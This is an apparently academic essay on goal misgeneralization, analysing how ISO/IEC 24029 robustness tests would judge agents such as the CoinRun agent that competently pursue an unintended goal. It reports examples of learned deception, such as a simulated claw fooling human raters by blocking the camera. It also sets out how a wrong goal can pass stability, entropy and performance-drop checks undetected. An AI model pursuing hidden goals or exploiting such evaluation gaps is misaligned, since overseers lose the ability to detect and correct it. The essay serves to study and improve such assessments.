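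Shah and colleagues could not decide whether one such model, InstructGPT, showed goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative regardless of harm, because its training contained few harmful questions. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the model did what it was trained to do, and the fault lay in the instructions. The answer alone does not show which explanation is right, and one of InstructGPT's developers could only guess that the ratings for such answers had been inconsistent.

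## Whether the definition of robustness covers goal misgeneralization

Read literally, the definition of robustness in Part 1 covers goal misgeneralization. The argument has four steps:

1. A robust system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances.
2. Performance means success at the intended task.
3. Goal misgeneralization lowers that success after some distribution shift.
4. A system that shows goal misgeneralization is therefore not robust.

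Shah and colleagues accept the conclusion, calling goal misgeneralization "a specific kind of robustness or generalization failure". They treat it as a strict subset of generalization failures, which also include systems that simply break in a new situation. But they were writing about machine learning in general, and the argument is less secure when an assessor has to apply the definition of robustness to a particular system.

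### Changes that nobody declared

No assessor can test a system under "any circumstances", the phrase used in the published Part 1 (clause 3.6, public preview). In the introduction to the published Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) instead uses "varying conditions", which is closer to practice. The assessor declares a set of changes, $M$, and the system passes if it maintains its performance under all of them.

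Let $D$ be the set of changes that make the intended goal and the learned goal call for different actions. For the CoinRun agent, $D$ includes moving the coin but not repainting the background or adding enemies. If $M$ and $D$ have no change in common, an agent that pursues the coin and an equally skilled agent that just runs right will get the same results. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{runs right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{pursues coin} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{runs right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{pursues coin})} \times \frac{P(\text{runs right})}{P(\text{pursues coin})}.$$

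The first fraction on the right is 1, so a pass does not change the odds. An assessor who thought the two goals equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, even if the agent has passed in 10,000 levels.

Every assessment misses failures outside the declared changes, but failures caused by noise usually come with some warning. A speech recogniser that fails in loud noise has probably already lost a few points of accuracy in moderate noise. A wrong goal may produce no such warning. The CoinRun agent can do well with harder obstacles and stranger backgrounds until somebody moves the coin. Even then, a small move may not reveal much, because an agent running to the right could pick up the coin on its way.

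### A metric that the wrong goal satisfies

In the public preview of the published Part 1, Clause 3 defines twelve terms, but not "performance". The claim that performance means success at the intended task has to come from related standards such as ISO/IEC 25059. In an assessment, performance is whatever the chosen metric measures.

Suppose a team measures the CoinRun agent's performance by how often it reaches the right-hand end of the level. In ordinary levels, this nearly equals how often it collects the coin. When the team moves the coin, an agent that learned to run right still reaches the end, so it maintains its performance and counts as robust despite having learned the wrong goal. An agent that learned to pursue the coin, as intended, would fail the test because collecting the coin ends the level early.

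Few teams would make such an obvious mistake, but they could make a subtler version of it with the agent that collects too many keys. Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting all the spare keys brings the agent no extra reward in an episode and lowers its time-discounted reward, which gives more weight to early successes. If each step of delay reduces the value of a chest by 1%, a chest opened at step 50 is worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ and one opened at step 100 only about 0.37. A team that only counts the chests opened by the end of the episode might see no drop in performance, provided the agent has time to finish.

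A metric can also be wrong from the start. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and people rewarded it. This was a fault in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization. But if an assessor asked the same people to judge success through the same camera, the claw would start with a high level of performance without holding the ball, and might well keep that level under many changes.

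Someone always has to turn what the designers want into something measurable. ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need" (published Part 1, clause 3.5, public preview), and validation as confirmation that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. If a requirement expresses the need badly, validation will confirm only that the system meets that flawed requirement.

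### A wrong goal that costs nothing yet

Goal misgeneralization lowers success after the shift, more or less by definition, but there is no drop to measure before it, when the CoinRun agent scores as well as an agent with the right goal.

Whether the wrong goal is already present in training depends on what counts as a goal. Shah and colleagues call any goal that fits a system's behaviour in training a "train goal", and a system can have several at once. "Collect the coin" and "move right" both fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training, but only "move right" fits it afterwards. On this view, there is no wrong goal to find in the training levels, because the behaviour there fits both descriptions. Someone who thinks of a goal as something inside the network might say that the agent was trying to reach the right-hand end all along. The experiments can't settle this. Hadshar (2023) notes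 in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that researchers have observed only how these systems behave, so the examples conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization.

The definition in Part 1 works on either view because it makes robustness an "ability". An agent that would run past a moved coin already lacks the ability to maintain its performance, even if nobody ever moves the coin. The definition therefore covers the failure before it happens, but monitoring that only compares the agent's current score with an earlier one does not.

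### One score for different failures

Even when the argument succeeds, its conclusion omits how the agent failed. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 95 of 100 ordinary levels and in 55 of 100 levels after some change. In the other 45 levels, the first agent dies or gets stuck, while the second dies in five and runs past the coin to the end in 40. Both agents' success rates fall by 40 percentage points, so both fail a test that allows a drop of at most ten.

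The team can't tell from the drop alone what to fix. The agent that keeps dying probably needs more practice with obstacles. The agent that runs past the coin needs training levels in which the coin moves, since more obstacle practice would only help it reach the wrong place.

The drop also does not show how bad the failure is. In Shah and colleagues' game with the coloured spheres, an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the wrong partner scores far below zero. A metric that includes the penalties shows this difference, but the share of episodes completed correctly does not, because a share cannot fall below zero. The team can recover some of the information about severity by choosing a better metric, but it has to measure something else as well to learn the cause.

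Not everyone classes goal misgeneralization as a robustness problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring, alignment (steering AI systems), and the hazards of deployment. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal would seem to belong under alignment. A company that organised its safety work this way could reasonably expect its robustness team to look for noise, attacks and unusual inputs, and somebody else to look for wrong goals.

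### Capability and goal as separate axes

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes measuring robustness along two axes, one for a system's capabilities and one for its objective. Mikulik had in mind networks that internally search for ways to achieve some objective, but the idea applies to the CoinRun agent even if it does no such search.

| After the coin has moved | Capabilities hold up | Capabilities fail |
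|---|---|---|
| Intended goal holds up | The agent collects the coin | The agent heads for the coin but falls into a pit |
| Intended goal does not | The agent runs past the coin to the end | The agent gets stuck, and its goal is hard to infer |

If robustness is measured on a single axis, three of these four outcomes look like poor performance. Mikulik concludes that more robustness is not always better, because robust capabilities are good only if the objective is robust too. The designers of some systems might prefer a system that becomes totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

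*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the two axes. A system has capability robustness if it does well at its own learned goal even in deployment. It has objective robustness if perfect pursuit of that learned goal would also serve the objective used in training. Hubinger defines plain robustness as doing well at the training objective even in deployment. By these definitions, the CoinRun agent has capability robustness but not objective robustness, and it is not robust in the plain sense. The two-axis view therefore leads to the same conclusion as the four-step argument and also explains why it holds.

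An earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper used the term "objective robustness failure". They later adopted Shah and colleagues' term "goal misgeneralization" for the same failure.

The separation matters most when a team tries to improve a system. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using two learned models. One predicts the state that will follow each action, and the other predicts the reward for each state. The agent generates many sequences of actions, uses the first model to predict where each would lead, scores the results with the second, and picks the best. If the first model is inaccurate, the agent blunders, and improving that model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model systematically overrates undesirable states, improving the first model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent will reach those states more reliably.

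Making an agent better at reaching its goal can make the outcome worse if the goal is wrong. Let $c$ be the probability that an agent reaches the state it is heading for. Suppose the designers assign 10 points to the intended state, −10 to the wrong state, and 0 to getting stuck. The expected score is then $10c$ with the right goal and $-10c$ with the wrong one. Raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the first score from 5 to 9 and lowers the second from −5 to −9. In CoinRun, where missing the coin carries no penalty, the same improvement in an agent with the wrong goal would be useless rather than harmful.

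Shah and colleagues saw something similar in an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to leave some. The agent learned continuously in an environment that never reset. At first it was clumsy and most of the trees survived. As its skill improved, anyone watching only its reward would have seen steady progress until it had cut down nearly everything. It then earned almost nothing for a long period before learning to chop sustainably. When the researchers removed the minimum rate of regrowth, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

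Hadshar describes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was faulty, and that the change was sometimes very sudden. These experiments concern incorrect rewards, so they support Ngo and colleagues' point only indirectly. Still, a team that responds to a failed robustness test by making its system more capable should first check which goal the system is pursuing.

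Mikulik concedes that a single axis has a clear measure, the difference between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, while his two axes had no obvious one. This is a serious disadvantage for a standard, because another team has to be able to repeat the assessment.

A reply to Hubinger's post, written for the *Alignment Newsletter*, predicts that performance will rise smoothly as developers use more computation, more data and larger networks, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. The CoinRun experiments suggest otherwise, at least for small agents, because varied obstacles improved the agent's skill, but its goal improved only when the coin was moved during training. If skill and goal improve with different kinds of training data, it makes sense to measure them separately.

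Almost any failure can also be redescribed as success at something else. For example, an agent stuck at the edge of the map could be described as succeeding at the goal of staying there. The two axes therefore depend on a rule such as Shah and colleagues' requirement that the task be non-trivial, and judging what is non-trivial won't always be as easy as in CoinRun.

### How the series uses the word "goal"

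In Part 1, a "robustness goal" is the assessor's requirement for how robust a system has to be and in which respects. A team whose system fails the assessment may add more goals. The table of contents in the public preview lists a clause headed "Robustness goal achievable using formal methods", which covers two properties, stability under interpolation and the maximum stable space. A team could write a robustness goal such as "the agent collects the coin wherever it is", but the term does not refer to anything the agent pursues.

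The 2022 draft of Part 2 comes closer to the safety researchers' sense. Clause 5.2 describes an agent that senses its environment and acts on it to achieve certain goals. A diagram of the agent, its environment and a goal is taken from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI. According to *Agentic AI*, a page from oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "takes actions to achieve its goals".

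The diagram includes neither designers nor training. It has one goal and does not show where that goal came from, so it cannot represent a difference between the intended goal and the learned one.

This makes the text around it ambiguous. ISO/IEC writes that a network is "technically capable of achieving its goal only if it is operating on appropriate inputs" (2022 draft of Part 2, clause 5.2). "Its goal" could mean the intended goal or the learned goal, and neither reading describes a capable agent with the wrong goal. Under the first reading, the CoinRun agent's failure with a moved coin looks like a lack of capability caused by an inappropriate input. Under the second, the agent achieves its goal even with the coin in the middle of the level, so the input was appropriate and nothing went wrong.

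The same clause is still useful because, to establish a domain, a team has to specify all the data attributes that are essential for the network to achieve its goal. A team that starts from the intended goal of collecting coins will almost certainly list the coin's position, since an agent has to reach a coin to collect it. A team that starts from the training levels could easily leave the position out because it never varied. ISO/IEC was probably not thinking of goal misgeneralization here, but a team that starts from the intended goal would be more likely to test for it.

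The advice has limits. In the sphere game, the intended goal is to visit the spheres in the right order. A list of essential attributes would include the order but might omit the partner's reliability, because the task description does not include a partner. To think of that attribute, the team would have to ask what else the agent could have learned to follow.

### Whether classifiers have goals to get wrong

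The main examples in the series are classifiers, such as the network that labels photographs as cars or aeroplanes. It seems odd to say that such a network competently pursues a goal. If the distinction doesn't apply to classifiers, a single measure of performance may be enough for most of the systems ISO/IEC had in mind.

Shah and colleagues' general account of misgeneralization includes classifiers. It concerns any trained function from inputs to outputs, whether the outputs are labels or actions, so the system need not act in the world. Two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network and training method, and partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights.

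Hadshar discusses an image classifier that learned to predict that a skin tumour was malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers and malignant tumours tended to appear together in the training data. One could say that the network is competent at detecting rulers but incompetent at detecting cancer. Hadshar uses the case to show that a wrong goal often appears as a capability failure in realistic settings, and suggests that developers are therefore unlikely to deploy systems with badly wrong goals. That is reassuring only if developers test the network on photographs without rulers and measure whether it detects cancer.

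Suppose half the tumours in a clinic's photographs are malignant, and a ruler appears in 90% of the malignant cases and 10% of the benign ones. A network that labels a tumour malignant whenever there is a ruler, and benign otherwise, is right 90% of the time. It is then tested on photographs people took at home, which contain no rulers and show malignant tumours in 5% of cases. The network labels every tumour benign, so its accuracy rises to 95%, but the share of malignant tumours it finds falls from 90% to zero. It still counts as robust under a test that only limits how far accuracy may drop.

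Shah and colleagues' provisional definition of capability helps apply the distinction here. Suppose two networks both rely on the ruler. One has learned to detect nothing else, while the other also computes the tumour's shape and colour in its inner layers but gives them almost no weight in its final answer. A little extra training on photographs without rulers would quickly make the second network a good detector of cancer, so it already has the capability, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The first network would have to learn the task almost from scratch. Yet both could give the same label to every test photograph, and an assessor who looked only at the labels could not then tell them apart.

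Adversarial examples are harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues use them to show how difficult it is to separate capability failures from goal misgeneralization in supervised learning, citing a debate over whether such examples are "bugs or features". If a tiny change to the pixels disrupts the network's processing, the failure is one of capability. But the network may be correctly applying a faint pattern that people can't see and that predicts the label in the training data. The failure then looks more like pursuit of the wrong goal.

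The language models that Mishra and colleagues trained on questions whose right answer was always A are in effect classifiers with four labels. Some evidence supported the distinction in that case, because several of the models sometimes reached the right answer in their written reasoning and then answered A anyway. Written reasoning does not always provide such evidence. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which language models picked up the same pattern from examples in the prompt, then gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. An ordinary image classifier produces no written reasoning.

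When a network only returns a label, the distinction also makes less difference to the harm. A missed tumour is just as dangerous whether the network classified tumours poorly or detected rulers instead. The pattern of errors does differ, since the ruler network misses every malignant tumour photographed without a ruler instead of a random few. But a team can find this by examining the errors group by group, without settling whether the network has a goal. The case for a separate axis is much stronger when a network chooses a long series of actions, because each competent step can take it further from what the designers wanted. Of the four properties in Part 2, only reachability was designed for such networks.

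## What the tests report about an agent that has learned the wrong goal

Nobody appears to have published an ISO/IEC 24029 assessment of an agent known to have the wrong goal. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from the texts of the series and from experiments run for other purposes. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes the closest application, a framework for reinforcement learning agents that manage congestion on power grids. The framework tests the agents by disturbing the data they receive, but leaves the grid unchanged. In CoinRun, the equivalent would be adding noise to the screen. The coin would still be at the end of the level, so the test could not distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs right.

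This section compares two equally skilled agents on each test. One is the CoinRun agent, simplified here as always running right. The other is a hypothetical agent that pursues the coin wherever it is.

### Stability

The network chooses an action for each picture of the level. To test stability, an assessor could move the coin within a picture and check whether the most likely action stays the same. The CoinRun agent runs right wherever the coin is, and this fault is why it passes. The coin-seeking agent fails because it has to jump for a coin overhead and turn round for a coin behind it.

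The comparison is more misleading if the assessor asks the open question of how far the coin can move before the action changes. The CoinRun agent's action doesn't change however far the coin moves, while the coin-seeking agent's often changes after a short move. A team that chose the agent with the larger stable region would pick the one that learned the wrong goal.

A careful assessor would not run this test, because ISO/IEC recommends stability where the expected answer stays similar (2022 draft of Part 2, clause 5.3.2), and the right action in CoinRun depends on where the coin is. But the assessor has to think about the coin to see this. Otherwise, they will probably test noise and new backgrounds, where both agents should do equally well.

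### Sensitivity

The CoinRun agent stays within any upper limit on variation, so the assessor needs to set a minimum. For example, the assessor could require the probability of moving left to rise by at least 50 percentage points when the coin moves from just ahead of the agent to just behind it. The CoinRun agent fails this test and the coin-seeking agent passes.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intended to get the coin if it would have behaved differently had the coin been guaranteed. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level carries on to the end regardless, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in various places stops heading for the end when a coin is right in front of it. The argument relies on results from Shah and colleagues rather than a new experiment, but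 it supports treating sensitivity to the coin as evidence about the goal.

A real measurement also needs a control. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. At the point in each maze where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, they replaced the part of the network's internal activity that tracks the cheese with the same part from another maze. The most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. An assessor who counted every change as a response to the cheese would overestimate the agent's sensitivity to it.

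All of this depends on someone having listed the position of the coin or cheese as an informative change. Neither the published Part 2 nor the December 2025 draft of Part 3 contains a procedure that would list it automatically.

### Relevance

Relevance looks more promising, because it concerns the grounds for an output as well as the output itself. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of analysis to CoinRun, tracing a trained network's estimate of its chance of success back to objects on the screen. The researchers found parts of the network that responded to coins, and others that responded to walls, enemies and buzzsaws. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

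An assessor who wanted the coin to be among the important inputs would probably have approved this network. Other researchers later ran it in levels with a moved coin, and it ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident. (Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

The two findings are compatible. In ordinary levels, a visible coin means that success is close, so a good estimate of success should rise when the coin appears, whatever goal the agent is pursuing. The estimate also comes from the critic, while the actor chooses the moves. The definition of relevance in the published Part 2 refers to only one output, so the assessor has to decide whether to explain the critic's output or the actor's.

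Langosco and colleagues made similar maps for the critic of their own agent. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps were otherwise hard to interpret, since buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate of success. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. An assessor who had decided beforehand that the coin should rank first would have been suspicious. Another might have accepted the wall's prominence, because an agent that has to jump over walls needs to see them.

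An attribution can also miss some of the ways a network detects an object. Hilton and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, so the attribution had found at least part of how the network detected them. But the share was 32.20% when they kept the original network and made the buzzsaws invisible, so the edited network evidently had other ways of detecting them.

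The maze agent is a harder case because the cheese does influence it. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese, and they could often send the agent to a location they chose by changing one of 32,768 internal values. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent seems to pursue the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others. A relevance check on a maze where it pursues the cheese could therefore show that the cheese matters without revealing that the agent pursues the corner in other mazes.

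Even a correct ranking of objects can leave the goal unclear. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisits the experiment in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line. An agent that picks the red line seems to prefer shape. But yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and agents with this preference also tended to favour one colour when choosing between a red line and a green one. The apparent preference for shape therefore seems to come from the colour channel the network uses to detect its target. A map that highlights the line would look the same under both explanations. The paper cites earlier work by Atrey and others, who concluded that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should also run counterfactual experiments. For the CoinRun agent, the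 sensitivity test is such an experiment, because it involves moving the coin and watching what the agent does.

### Reachability

Most people listing failure states for a game like CoinRun would begin with falling into lava and hitting an enemy. The CoinRun agent is good at avoiding both, so it would do well on a test based on that list. The state that reveals its fault is being at the right-hand wall with the coin uncollected. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture of an agent in this state, jumping against the wall with the coin visible behind it.

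A test for whether the agent ends up at the wall without the coin must start from levels where the coin is away from the wall, as well as from ordinary levels. In ordinary levels, the coin is next to the wall, so the agent can hardly reach the wall without collecting it. If the test started only from those levels, a team could correctly prove that the agent never ends up at the wall without the coin.

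Once the team has specified both, the test is cheap. An agent with nine possible actions and 1,000 steps has about $10^{954}$ sequences available, far too many to sample thoroughly, but this failure is not rare. If the agent ended up in the state in a quarter of the levels with a moved coin, 20 such levels would all miss it with a probability of

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%.$$

The team doesn't need an accurate model of the game either, since it can simply run the game.

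### Proofs around the training levels

Suppose a team proves that the agent's action stays the same when each colour value in a training picture changes by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Removing a yellow coin from a dark background requires changes of well over 100 in some pixels. The proof therefore covers an enormous number of pictures, but none in which the coin has moved. Proving the property for all 100,000 training levels would not cover a moved coin either, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every level.

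The team could instead define the region by the coin's position and prove that the agent takes the same action wherever the coin is. This would be a valid proof of stability, but it would also show that the agent ignores the coin. To detect the fault by formal verification, the team has to specify that the agent must reach the coin from every permitted starting position. The verification tool should then return a counterexample.

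### Performance drops

A drop in performance clearly reveals some failures of these agents. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. In one run, a network trained on 100 levels completed 99.96% of those but only 61.81% of new levels. A network trained on 100,000 levels completed 99.57% of those and 99.25% of new ones. A test with any sensible threshold for the drop would fail the first network and pass the second.

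But the new levels also had the coin at the end, so the second network's excellent result is no evidence about its goal. Cross-validation has the same weakness. The team divides the data into several parts, then tests on each part a network trained on the others. ISO/IEC suggests in the December 2025 draft of Part 3 that low variability between these tests is a sign of robustness. With the CoinRun levels, each part would have the coin in the same place, so the results could agree almost perfectly.

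If the team moves the coin and counts the levels in which the agent collects it, the measured success rate will drop. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent that collected the coin in 95% of ordinary levels would lose about 36 percentage points, enough to fail any likely threshold. If the team instead counted the levels in which the agent reached the right-hand end, the drop would largely disappear.

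The verdict is right, but 59% gives a misleading idea of the fault. It suggests an agent that usually goes for the coin and sometimes fails. Langosco and colleagues had anticipated this and calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a crude program that cycles through three moves, all of them to the right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels without using the screen at all. One way to correct for such accidents is to ask how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the agent covers:

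$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.5913 - 0.5550}{1 - 0.5550} \approx 0.08,$$

where $s$ is the agent's score and $b$ is the baseline. This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Even 8% is probably too generous, because the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava better than the crude program does, and so survives to run into more coins.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent that they had retrained, with a proprietary algorithm, to pursue the coin. It collected the coin 71.70% of the time. The retrained agent turns back for a coin that the ordinary one leaves behind, yet their scores are less than 13 points apart. A team that saw only the scores could easily think that one agent was just somewhat better at the same task.

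Averaging over different kinds of level can hide the drop. If the coin moves in one test level out of ten, the agent that scored 95% in ordinary levels scores about 91.4% overall, which passes a test that allows a loss of five points. Evaluating the levels with a moved coin separately would reveal the 59% score on them, but only if the team had already identified moving the coin as a perturbation.

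### Confidence and smoothness

The CoinRun agent may also score well on the draft's indirect measures. Suppose it chooses "right" with a probability of 97% and divides the rest equally among the other eight actions. Its entropy is then about 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 3.17. A coin-seeking agent that chooses between two equally good routes to a coin with a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. Lower entropy is considered better, so the agent that ignores the coin gets the better score.

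Entropy could be more useful for the maze agent. If the agent's action probabilities are nearly even where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, high entropy would point to the places where its behaviour depends on the layout.

The CoinRun agent probably also does well under the approaches based on separability and curvature, for the same reason it does well on stability. Because it does not respond to the coin, one less thing can change its decision, and its outputs are likely to vary in a simpler way. Adversarial testing looks for small changes that alter the action, but this agent's fault is that its action stays the same after a large change.

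### Field trials

In a field trial, testers don't have to think of moving the coin if its position changes without their intervention. A person watching the agent jump against the wall with the coin behind it would see at once that something was wrong, whatever the official metric was.

The change may be too rare for a trial to reveal the wrong goal. If the coin is out of place in one level out of 500, a trial of 300 levels has about a 45% chance of including at least one such level. The agent would still collect roughly 59% of the moved coins, so the chance of seeing it miss one is only about 22%. The team would learn little about the agent's goal from a trial with no misses.

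### The verdicts together

A test can catch this agent only if it includes a change that makes the two goals require different actions and measures something that differs between those actions. In a field trial, such a change can occur by chance, but in all the other tests the assessor has to think of it. For CoinRun, this takes one idea and a few dozen levels, but in the game with the coloured spheres, the assessor would have had to suspect that the agent was following its partner.

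| Test | Verdict on the CoinRun agent | What the assessor must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under noise or new backgrounds | Same as for a coin-seeking agent | Nothing about the coin |
| Stability when the coin moves | Pass, because of the fault | That the right action depends on the coin, and so the test is unsuitable |
| Sensitivity, upper limit only | Pass | That the agent also needs to respond to some changes |
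| Sensitivity, with a lower limit | Fail | That the coin's position is informative |
| Relevance | Depends on the assessor's judgement | Which output to explain and how much the coin should matter |
| Reachability of lava and enemies | Pass | Nothing about the coin |
| Reachability of the wall without the coin | Fail, if the coin can start elsewhere | The failure state and the starting positions that lead to it |
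| Proof around training pictures | Same as for a coin-seeking agent | Nothing about the coin |
| Performance drop in new ordinary levels | Pass | Nothing about the coin |
| Performance drop with moved coins, counting coins | Fail, though the average understates the fault | That the coin can move and that collecting it is the task |
| Performance drop with moved coins, counting levels run to the end | Pass | That reaching the end is not the task |
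| Entropy | Favourable, if the agent acts confidently | Nothing about the coin |
| Field trial | Fail, if the coin moves and somebody notices the miss | The intended goal |

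## Tests that separate a wrong goal from a lost capability

An agent that collects fewer coins may have the wrong goal or may have lost a capability, so an assessor needs at least one more measurement to tell which. Researchers have tried several, including recording where failed runs end and inspecting the trained policy.

### Counting where the runs end

The simplest addition is to count capability failures as well as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues counted both, but they counted capability failures on levels like those used in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent that handled ordinary levels well but died whenever the coin was in a new place would have had low counts of both.

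Paired levels would fix this. A team could, for example, make 200 levels, each in two versions that differ only in the coin's position, and run the agent once in each version.

| Outcome | Coin at the end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 190 | 118 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 72 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 10 | 10 |

Success falls by 36 percentage points, and all of the fall comes from runs that reach the wrong place.

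Counts can also show that a goal is only partly wrong. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues counted apples and shields separately and compared each agent with one that moved at random. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on long episodes picked up shields about as often as the random agent. The agent trained on short episodes shifted partly towards apples but still collected too many shields, so its goal was between the intended one and always preferring shields.

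Researchers measured the agent's tendencies directly in the tree-chopping game. At several points in training, they tested its "affinity" for trees with different numbers of trees left, where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 1 is chopping as greedily as possible. The results looked bad around the time the reward first peaked, because the agent still went for trees when only one to three remained. Much later, after it had learned to chop sustainably, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven.

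Someone must list the possible wrong destinations or habits before making any of these measurements. The agent that spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen would probably count as stuck, even though it was still pursuing keys.

### The probability test

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization replaces the short list of destinations with a weighted average over many possible goals. It uses a method that Orseau and others published in 2018, which compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under one explanation, the system is an "agent" heading for some goal. Under the other it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for turning what it observes into a move. The probability of the trajectory under the "agent" explanation is

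$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R).$$

$R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward, and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is its probability before anyone sees the trajectory $\tau$. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the chance that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce $\tau$. The probability under the "device" explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of weighted average, taken over the possible fixed rules instead of the possible goals. A system counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average in the test environment. If it also earns little reward there, it has misgeneralized its goal.

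Suppose a mouse takes ten steps through a winding maze to a corner. There are 100 squares it might have been heading for, all equally likely beforehand, and a mouse heading for the corner would make each of these moves 90% of the time. The other 99 goals explain the path badly, so

$$p_{\text{agt}} \approx \tfrac{1}{100} \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0035.$$

If no simple rule reproduces the turns, a device has a one-in-four chance of guessing each move, so $p_{\text{dev}} \approx 0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. The mouse is goal-directed.

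Suppose instead that the ten steps run straight along a corridor to its right-hand end. The rule "if the next square is empty, go right" produces these steps. If a quarter of all possible rules include that instruction, and devices also slip 10% of the time, then $p_{\text{dev}} \approx 0.25 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.087$. That is 25 times $p_{\text{agt}}$, so this mouse counts as a device even though it reached the same kind of place.

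This provides a measurable version of the objection that the CoinRun agent has no goal and just presses "right". The objection would probably hold on flat ground. The evidence that the agent has a goal is that it makes jumps and detours that no simple rule would produce.

### Validation in a gridworld

Langosco and colleagues tried the comparison on a 20-by-20 grid. Every square the agent could reach was an equally probable goal. A device could observe only the kind of square ahead of it in the direction of its last move. The researchers generated four kinds of path to imitate the behaviour they wanted to classify, rather than using trained agents.

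| Path | How they generated it | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | Shortest route to the usual goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost capability | Random moves from a new start, unless they cross a memorised route, which the path then follows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
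| Robust | Shortest route to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the third or fourth column means a more probable path. For the paths to the wrong goal, the gap between the two columns is 15.9, so the goal-directed explanation is about $e^{15.9}$, or eight million, times as probable as the other. For the paths with a lost capability, both explanations are poor. Fifty random moves in four directions have a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, which is about the same as the value for the devices.

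The test separates a lost capability from the other three cases very clearly, but it gives the wrong goal and the right one the same score. The reward has to separate those two. To find out which goal the system is pursuing, the assessor can update the probability of each candidate:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

For the mouse in the winding maze, almost all the probability goes to the corner.

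The validation is easier than a real case because the paths representing incapable agents are mostly random moves. A trained agent that can't jump might still walk purposefully to the foot of a ledge with the coin on top, and the test could well classify its path as goal-directed.

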